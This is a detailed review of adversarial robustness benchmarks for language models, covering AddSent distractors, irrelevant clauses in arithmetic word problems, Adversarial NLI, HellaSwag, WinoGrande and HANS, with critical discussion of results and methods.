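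A SQuAD model can often pick out the right stretch of a paragraph without understanding much. If the question asks for a quarterback, a name close to the question's other words is a good guess. Jia and Liang wanted a score that such guessing would not raise. They defined an adversary $A$ as any procedure that takes a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and its answer $a$, and sometimes the model $f$ as well, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the altered examples:

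$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big),$$

where $D$ is the test set and $v$ is the F1 score. Without $A$, the same formula gives ordinary accuracy. The measure is only meaningful if a person would still accept the answer after the change, and if the altered example stays close to the original.

Their main adversary, AddSent, leaves the question alone and adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph. One SQuAD question asks, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent builds a distractor for it in four steps:

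1. Alter the question. AddSent swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer of the same type. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose a fake answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun, for which the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 hand-written grammar rules do this, and the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
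4. Repair the statement. Five crowdworkers each correct it, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then runs the model on every surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The first step makes the test fair, because a sentence about NBC and foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC and domestic distribution. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could pass as an answer, in which AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

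A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny, which needs extensive access, starts with ten random common words and changes them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. This can take thousands of queries per question. The search also needs the probability the model gives to each possible answer, because the top answer alone changes too rarely to guide it. The result is gibberish full of the question's words. AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

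| Adversary | Text added | Access to the model | Average F1 of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most harmful approved sentence | A few queries, answers only | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words, some from the question | Up to thousands of queries, with probabilities | 6.7 |

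### How far models and people fell

Jia and Liang developed their adversaries on four models and then ran AddSent on twelve others. F1 fell for every model, and the average across all sixteen dropped from 75.4 to 36.4.

Human F1 fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, mainly because AddSent counts the worst result for each question over as many as five versions of the paragraph, which gives people more chances to slip. A reader with a 5% chance of slipping on each version would slip at least once in five readings about 23% of the time, even if the distractors had no effect. On AddOneSent, which uses a single version, human F1 was 89.2. Among answers that were right before the change and wrong after it, 96.6% of the models' answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's.

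AddOneSent is the fairer test for models too, because a model's answers can vary between versions for reasons that have little to do with being misled. The sixteen models averaged just under 47 on it, a loss of about 29 points, while people lost 3.4.

The models' weakness was overstability, the opposite of the oversensitivity that pixel attacks exploit. An overstable model might treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. One SQuAD question asks how Kenya curbs corruption. After the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was added to the paragraph, a model answered "corruption".

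Two patterns in the results support this diagnosis. The strongest version of BiDAF, one of the four development models, was more likely to still answer correctly when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. The paragraph contained a four-word phrase from the question for 41.5% of the questions the model still got right, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model also did better on short questions, where changing one word can make the distractor irrelevant. A distractor based on a long question still shares many of its words after such a change.

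AddSent distractors chosen to fool one model also fooled others. BiDAF scored 39.1 on AddSent examples chosen against a different model, lower than its 46.9 on random distractors. AddAny's gibberish transferred much less well, and word sequences that cut one model's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. AddAny probably exploited peculiarities of the model it was run against, while AddSent exploited a weakness that the models shared.

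### Retraining, and larger reading models

Training on distractors helped mostly against distractors like those used in training. Jia and Liang generated one for every training example, without having crowdworkers correct them, and retrained a BiDAF model. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4 with almost no loss on ordinary questions. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar fake answers.

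Larger pretrained models did better without such training. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, training them further on examples of each task. The best AddSent score was 84.1 F1, 9.7 points below the same model's score on ordinary questions. The best AddOneSent score was 85.0, which was 8.8 points below. The loss on AddOneSent had shrunk from about 29 points to about 9, but was still larger than the 3.4 points that people had lost. Scores on the two tests had also moved closer together, perhaps because the newer models were more consistent, or because the later study used a fixed set of distractors instead of searching for the worst one for each model.

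Small models remain vulnerable. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested two sizes of the language model ELECTRA, scoring them by exact match instead of F1. The version with 14 million parameters fell from 78.2% to 54.0% under AddSent, and the one with 110 million fell from 85.5% to 68.9%. Training the larger version on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% AddSent examples raised it to 88.4% on AddSent and 90.0% on ordinary questions. A further method, which trained it to tell similar names apart, left a gap of 0.8 points between the two scores.

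These gains are hard to trust as evidence of better reading, because the added training used the same kind of distractor as the test. The 2017 retraining result shows how misleading that can be. Some test questions may also have appeared in the training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh analysed errors on 3,560 AddSent examples and trained on 1,779, almost exactly half as many, so they may have split one collection in two. AddSent contains several versions of many questions, and unless the split kept those versions together, the model would have seen some test questions, with their answers, during training.

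### False trails across several paragraphs

Later large language models can answer questions without fine-tuning, and by 2024 some of them were no longer misled by simple word overlap. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested such models on HotpotQA, whose questions require a reader to combine facts from two paragraphs while ignoring eight others. AddDoc, a 2019 attack that inserts paragraphs sharing words with the question, had worked well on earlier fine-tuned models but did not lower the scores of any of the three large models tested. Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 F1 to 54.6.

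Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built distractors that form a complete but false line of reasoning. They split each question into its two parts, changed a detail, and had GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs leading to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs identify the game as Spy Hunter and the remake's creator as Adam Dawes. The fake ones describe another 1983 combat game, Road Blaster, made by Atari, and credit its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered Jonathan Fields. To answer correctly, a reader has to notice that the fake paragraphs describe a game by Atari, not Bally Midway.

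The fake paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. With four fake paragraphs, GPT-3.5 fell from 78.5 F1 to 43.1 and Llama-2-70B from 72.7 to 51.3. GPT-4 lost 14 points. The two Llama models and Mixtral, another open model, lost more when the fake paragraphs led from one to the next than when they were unrelated, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with unrelated ones.

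The test would be unfair if the fake paragraphs contradicted the real ones. Bhuiya and colleagues checked a sample of 232 by hand, discarded 13 that did, and found in a user study that people had no difficulty picking out the right answer. Later tests of misleading passages do not always make this distinction. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) separates passages that contradict the correct one from passages that look relevant but are about a different subject. If one passage names the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building and another names Taipei 101, the model has to choose which source to trust, and careful reading may not settle the choice. AddSent's distractors are about a different subject. Won and colleagues intend their system to decline to answer in both cases, although they train its distractor filter only on contradictory passages. Declining is cautious, but a careful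 reader could still answer when the passages don't conflict.

### Reasoning models and misleading context

Added text can still lower the scores of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on eleven existing datasets. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a distractor that a language model had written for the particular question. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 77.8 with nothing added, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a chat history and 48.0 with a tailored distractor.

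These averages somewhat exaggerate the damage. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's lowest scores. With the ordinary mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops 23 points, from 80.2 to 57.0, instead of 30. Their largest reported drop, about 80% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, becomes about 45%. Much of the difference comes from one customer-service task where the model's score was already only 10.2.

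Even so, some individual losses are large. On two datasets of questions that draw on several documents, tailored distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. On a third reading dataset, SealQA, it lost only 1.6 points. On the first dataset, where Gemini lost 51 points, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b lost 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 6.7. DeepSeek-R1 lost far more there to a random document than to a tailored distractor, which is hard to explain and makes the finer comparisons look unreliable. Human scores on the same passages would help show how much of each drop is a failure of reading. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

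Lee and colleagues found that with distractors present, accuracy fell as the models' chains of thought grew longer. This doesn't prove that extra reasoning caused the errors, because models also tend to write more about problems that are harder for them. The researchers also found that rewarding a small Qwen3 model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning, as well as for correct answers, raised its average score with tailored distractors from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 16.7.

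### An irrelevant clause in an arithmetic problem

Arithmetic word problems allow a similar test, because a writer can add a sentence without changing the calculation. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the final question of each. They varied the added sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its number to create a dataset of 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC.

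In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. OpenAI's Codex model, prompted with a worked example, then answered $96. It had multiplied the price of the soap by twelve and had not used the number ten. Across a sample of 4,000 problems, distractors like this cut its accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. Codex solved only 6 of the 100 original problems every time, whichever distractor in the sample was added.

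As with AddSent, the added sentence did more harm when it resembled the original text. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not, while the size of the number in the sentence made much less difference. But the model could usually find the right answer with an extra instruction or more attempts. Telling it that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the problems.

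The starting score of 95.0% was unusually high because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. On a wider sample of GSM8K problems, the same model and prompt solved about 60%. Some of the chosen problems were probably near the limit of the model's ability, so it might have failed on them after any change of wording. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults, so a drop alone does not show that the failure is peculiar to models.

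Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the irrelevant information look more relevant. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added clauses that seem to call for an operation but don't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

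| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. When they put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before the question, it made no clear difference for some models. Some weaker models improved substantially, though, which complicates the conclusion.

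Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to the statistics behind the much smaller drop that occurred when only names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions. The objection does not apply to the losses on GSM-NoOp, which are far too large to be due to chance.

The wording of the problems is another reason for doubt. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, because donating food doesn't change what it cost. But people don't usually add a condition to a question unless they want it considered, so a reader might reasonably subtract the donated items and get $39, as o1-preview and o1-mini did. The kiwi problem is clearer. Human scores on GSM-NoOp would show how many of its problems also mislead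 people.

### Separating the misleading clause from the extra text

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp problems. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the test and added controls. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed misleading clauses, and a person chose one for each template. Qu and Gomes also wrote neutral additions of the same length, some with the same number as the misleading clause and some with no number. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

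| Addition to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral text without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral text with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| A clause that requires an extra step | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| A misleading clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length alone did almost no harm. Adding an unused number lowered Llama's score by about five points, and adding the misleading clause lowered it by 17. The misleading clause required no extra work, yet it did much more damage than a clause that made the problem longer to solve. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply struggle with longer problems.

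Qu and Gomes then looked for where in Llama the error arises. They mainly used activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another to see where they change the answer. They took problems that Llama solved with neutral text but not with the misleading clause, and copied its internal values from the neutral run into the misleading one. Copying at layers up to the 22nd of 80 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments indicate that in this range of layers the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers and calculates. On their account, the misleading clause corrupts only the selection of operations.

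They tested this by changing the strength of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Doubling the output of 134 heads that seemed to resist the distractor corrected 51% of the failed problems. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%, so an arbitrary change was enough to reverse about one failure in five. Strengthening heads that seemed to favour the distractor also corrected 33%, which does not entirely fit the explanation.

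Qu and Gomes interpret their result as a local failure rather than a general breakdown of reasoning. That weakens the broad claim of Mirzadeh and colleagues, since a model that can represent a problem, plan a solution and carry it out is doing more than matching surface patterns. But the models fail at deciding which operations a problem calls for, which is arguably the part that most deserves to be called reasoning.

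### Newer arithmetic tests

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided doubtful wording by generating problems from graphs of quantities and the relations between them. Because the graph determines the answer, it also determines which information is irrelevant. The distractors still affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on strong distractors improved accuracy on problems both inside and outside the training distribution. This is more encouraging than the 2017 result, where retraining barely helped once the distractor was moved.

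Irrelevant quantities have misled reasoning models less than ordinary ones. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on school-level problems in Bangla. The accuracy of an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset when distractors appeared. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points but wrote about five times as much text. Quantities belonging to someone or something related to the problem's subject caused the most errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025) likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse as the number of irrelevant details increased. Models generally see much less Bangla than English in training, so these losses may overstate the problem in English.

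On harder mathematics in English, tailored distractors only slightly lowered the accuracy of the strongest models that Lee and colleagues tested. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem contest for strong secondary-school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 83.2% and gpt-oss-120b from 93.0% to 90.0%, a drop of about one problem each. DeepSeek-R1, however, fell from 76.0% to 41.4%.

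## Do language models fail on questions that people or filters chose against them?

Language models still get many of these questions wrong, though fewer than in 2019, and results vary sharply between datasets. On HellaSwag, where an algorithm chose the incorrect answer options, the best models had matched human accuracy by 2024. On the hardest part of Adversarial NLI, where people wrote the questions, open models with up to 33 billion parameters scored about 45% to 72% in tests from 2025 and 2026. The leading commercial models are much larger and probably do better.

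### How people wrote questions to fool a model

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage, called the context or premise, and then a sentence, called the hypothesis. It must decide whether the passage makes the sentence definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Most training examples came from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes SNLI as having about 570,000 pairs and MultiNLI as having 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing.

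Models did well on SNLI and MultiNLI, partly because the hypothesis often gave the label away. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that the language model RoBERTa, trained on the hypotheses without their contexts, still got 71.4% of SNLI and about 60% of MultiNLI right. Guessing among the three labels would get 33%.

Nie and colleagues built their dataset by paying people to look for a model's weaknesses. In one example, the context described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A writer was asked to contradict this and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered that the context entails this sentence, probably because it matched the words without accounting for the contrast.

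The writers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each received a context and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why they thought it had failed, and two other people labelled the pair. If those two disagreed, a third person decided. For the melee weapons pair, the first checker chose contradiction, the second neutral and the third contradiction. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed.

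### Three rounds against stronger models

Nie and colleagues repeated the procedure three times. After each round, they trained a stronger model, partly on the pairs they had just collected, and asked people to fool it.

| Round | Model to fool | Contexts | Training pairs | Test pairs | Verified model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
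| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is a successor trained on more text. In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt so writers could not rely on the quirks of a single network. The last column gives the share of all collected pairs that fooled the model and passed the human check. For Wikipedia contexts alone, this share fell to 6.9% in round 3. The median number of attempts per context rose from two in round 1 to four in the later rounds.

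These error rates measure the models' progress only if the writers stay equally skilled and motivated. That is uncertain, because Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the work got harder. Still, people without special training could fool the best models of 2019 within a few minutes.

The training sets include attempts that failed to fool the model, but the test sets contain only verified errors, so BERT, the target in round 1, scored zero on that round. The RoBERTa models that writers tried to fool in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds, well below chance. These low scores follow from how the questions were selected, but other models also struggled. XLNet, which nobody had tried to fool, scored 48.3% on round 3 even after training on all three rounds.

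Training on the Adversarial NLI pairs helped most with round 1. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on rounds 1, 2 and 3. After further training on Adversarial NLI and a collection of fact-checking claims, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, and did no worse on the ordinary tests.

Even the 44.4% overstates the model's ability. A version of the same model that never saw the contexts scored 42.8% on round 3, so seeing them added less than two points. Nie and colleagues concluded that the questions were too hard for the model. They ruled out poor training data as the cause by showing that a model trained only on Adversarial NLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI. But the 42.8% also means that most of the model's small advantage over chance could have come from the wording of the hypotheses, since contradictions, for instance, may contain more negations.

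Nie and colleagues labelled 500 pairs from each round by hand to see what kinds of reasoning had fooled the models. Reasoning about numbers, often dates and ages, appeared in 38% of the pairs in round 1 and 32% in round 2. For round 3 they give both 10% and 17%, and only the lower figure fits their reported average. The share of pairs that required outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. In one of these pairs, a crowd chants the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch, and the hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew its name. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) later extended this hand-labelling to all 3,200 pairs in the three development sets.

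Nie and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to resist the earlier tricks, so writers had to invent harder ones. That is plausible, but round 3 also added fiction, debates and how-to guides, which tend to contain fewer dates than encyclopedia articles.

### How filters choose wrong answers

An algorithm can take over the search for weaknesses if it has enough candidates to choose from. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues did this in 2018 for SWAG, a dataset of about 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a moment from a video and offers four possible endings. The right ending is the video's next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

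Machine-written text of that period had a recognisable style, so a classifier could have found the human ending without understanding the scene. Adversarial filtering replaces the wrong endings that are easy to recognise:

1. Generate a large pool of wrong endings for each question, and pick a few at random.
2. Split the questions randomly into two parts. Train a filter model $f$ on the first part to give real endings a higher score than generated ones.
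3. Run the filter on the second part. A wrong ending $x^-$ is easy if the filter scores it below the real ending $x^+$, that is, if $f(x^+) > f(x^-)$. Replace easy endings with others from the pool that get higher scores.
4. Split the questions again and repeat until the filter's accuracy stops falling.

People then checked the results, since a generated ending can happen to make sense.

SWAG stayed hard only as long as models resembled its filters. Those filters were small networks that relied mainly on style, and within months BERT scored about 86%, close to the human score of 88%. Zellers and colleagues responded in 2019 with HellaSwag, which used the same filtering process, but with BERT as the filter and a better language model to generate the wrong endings. BERT scored below 50% on it, while people scored above 95%.

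HellaSwag took longer to solve than SWAG, but models now do about as well as people on it too. LLM Stats' *HellaSwag*, a web page that collects published scores, lists 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 95.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4, both of which are several generations old. The format probably made HellaSwag easier to solve than Adversarial NLI, because choosing the likeliest ending is close to what language models are trained to do. The wrong endings also came from a 2019-era generator, and a model that writes much better may easily detect its mistakes.

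### AFLite and WinoGrande

AFLite, another filtering algorithm, deletes whole questions instead of swapping their wrong answers, so it also works on datasets that people wrote. It runs as follows:

1. Use a pretrained model to turn every example into an embedding, and keep these embeddings fixed.
2. Train many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random portion of the examples, and test each classifier on the examples it did not see.
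3. Give every example $i$ a predictability score,

$$s(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i \text{ when held out}}{\text{all predictions for } i \text{ when held out}}.$$

4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold such as 0.75, and repeat until few examples exceed it.

AFLite is milder than the filter behind ImageNet-A because it removes only easy examples, the ones a linear classifier keeps getting right without having trained on them. A linear classifier can do little reasoning of its own, so these examples probably contain a cue that many others share.

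Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues used this filter in 2019 to build WinoGrande, whose questions require working out what a word refers to. In the classic example of this type, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 problems, and about 12,000 remained after filtering. People get 94% right. The best model at the time, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the dataset, got 79%.

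Language models now score high on WinoGrande too, at least when fine-tuned on its training questions. Google's ST-MoE, fine-tuned this way, scored about 96% in 2022. GPT-4, with only five examples in its prompt, scored 87.5% in 2023. Later general-purpose models have probably closed the remaining gap.

Filtering can also improve training data. Miralles-González and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered SNLI with AFLite and trained RoBERTa on the remaining examples. The model improved substantially on HANS, a test of whether models rely on word matching, but less on Adversarial NLI.

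### HANS, a test built from templates

The builders of HANS did not search for a particular model's errors. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected in 2019 that NLI models say "entailed" whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, and they built sentence pairs in which this rule gives the wrong answer. Their templates produced 30,000 pairs that test three versions of the rule:

- **Lexical overlap.** The hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
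- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

HANS has two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and researchers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed" (*When Does Meaning Backfire?*, 2025). Half the pairs are entailed, and models that follow the rule get these right for the wrong reason. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) notes that accuracy on this half is typically near 100%, so only the other half shows whether a model relies on the rule.

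By 2023, fine-tuned models could handle the first version of the rule but not the other two. Gupta and colleagues found best scores of 98.9% on lexical overlap, 70.3% on subsequence and 71.2% on constituent among models fine-tuned on ordinary inference data. Miralles-González and colleagues later tested three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, which reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
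|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 88.8% | 73.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 89.3% | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 33 billion | 91.0% | 76.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 33 billion, trained on Adversarial NLI | 98.2% | 77.8% | 92.4% |

Larger models did much better on constituents but hardly any better on subsequences. If these scores cover both halves of each set, and the model gets nearly all the entailed pairs right, a score of 76% means it still gets about half of the misleading subsequence pairs wrong. Some of these errors may come from the templates. One template pairs a premise like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with "The managers heard the secretary", and a reader could dispute the intended label. These figures don't show that HANS is solved, but they don't cover the larger reasoning models of 2026.

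Better training data can help small models with HANS too. Gupta and colleagues trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on WANLI. This dataset contains 107,885 pairs that GPT-3 drafted and people edited. The model's accuracy on each part of HANS was not much lower than on WANLI's own test set. Its test-set accuracy was only 78.3%, though, which left less room for a drop than the roughly 90% that models reach on MultiNLI.

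### Adversarial NLI since GPT-3

In 2020, GPT-3 became the first very large language model that developers tested on Adversarial NLI without fine-tuning. Its smaller versions all scored at chance. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, stayed near chance on the first two rounds and reached about 40% on the third when its prompt contained solved examples.

Later scores are much higher. The table mixes several ways of testing, so small differences between its rows mean little.

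| Model and year of test | How it learned the task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2019 | Fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI and other sets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Examples in the prompt | near chance | 34.0% | about 40% |
| Megatron-Turing, 2022 | Examples in the prompt | – | 39.6% | – |
| Best of Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | Fine-tuned on ordinary inference data | 66.0% | 53.5% | 49.6% |
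| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Examples in the prompt | – | – | under 70% |
| Qwen2.5 33B, 2025 | Instruction only, step-by-step reasoning | 79.8% | 70.8% | 66.1% |
| The same, further trained, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on round 3 | 83.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 2026 | Examples in the prompt | – | – | 66.8 (F1) |

Megatron-Turing, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-3 on round 2 when the prompt contained no examples and 5.6 points higher when it contained several. Three years later, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table scored 31 points higher than Megatron-Turing with about a sixteenth of the parameters, so size cannot explain that improvement. Qwen2.5 learned from more and better-chosen text, had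 extra training in following instructions, and wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The scores do not show how much each contributed.

Within a family of models, however, size helps. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. Accuracy on round 3 rose with each step in size. These were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and they had to pick an answer without reasoning first. All did poorly with no examples in the prompt. A single example improved them markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. One solved example teaches very little about inference, so much of the weakness without examples was probably a failure to understand what they were being asked to do.

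Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch and tracked their scores during training. On Adversarial NLI, the 70-billion-parameter model began to improve after training on about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model improved much more slowly.

A model could score well from memory if the web text it was trained on contained the test questions. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens that the test items shared with the training data. Nearly every Adversarial NLI item shared at least one, most likely because the contexts come from public sources such as Wikipedia. The researchers found no convincing sign that this overlap had raised the scores.

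As with ImageNet-A, larger Qwen2.5 models gained much more on the difficult test than on the ordinary one. Going from 7 to 33 billion parameters added about 12 points on each round of Adversarial NLI, but only 3.5 on MultiNLI.

### Training a model to reason about inference

Miralles-González and colleagues then trained the Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it how to reach them. For each question the model writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a label. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward in the group is $\mu$, its advantage is

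$$A_i = r_i - \mu.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When every answer to a question is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore used only round 3 training questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong on a first attempt, which amounts to further adversarial filtering.

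The largest model gained 6.1 points on round 3 of Adversarial NLI and about 4 on each of the other two rounds, which it had not trained on. It also gained 5.2 points on SNLI and 3.8 on MultiNLI. Its score fell only on the constituent part of HANS. The smallest model gained on all three rounds but got worse on several other difficult tests. This suggests that the larger model learned something more general about inference, while the smaller one partly adapted to the style of the training questions.

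Older and smaller models still beat these Qwen models on the ordinary tests. A RoBERTa with 355 million parameters scored 93.1% on SNLI, against 90.2% for the best Qwen model, but the best earlier RoBERTa scored only 47.7% on round 3. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute the older models' lead on SNLI to misleading patterns in the data that happen to help there. Fine-tuned models also learn how a dataset's annotators apply the labels, such as how they separate neutral from contradiction, which would help on SNLI even without those patterns.

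One higher score on round 3 is doubtful. HyperAI's list of published results, *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, gives 74.8% for a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters that was trained to explain its answers. Miralles-González and colleagues got much lower scores when they tried to reproduce the work, whose code was not available.

The most recent results are from *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), which tested six open models, a small and a larger one from each of three families. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. With no examples in the prompt, the small models scored 45.5 to 47.0 on round 3, and the larger ones, with up to 30 billion parameters, scored 60.0 to 61.5. Using the best number and length of examples raised the top score to 66.8. Within each family, the larger model's best score was 11 to 15 points above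 the smaller one's.

Round 3 therefore remains difficult for open models of this size. Faulty questions can explain only part of the shortfall, since the expert who examined the pairs for Nie and colleagues found about 3% of round 3 ambiguous or debatable. The strongest reasoning models of 2026 may score well above 72%, but developers seldom publish a score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, relies on developers' own reports for Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

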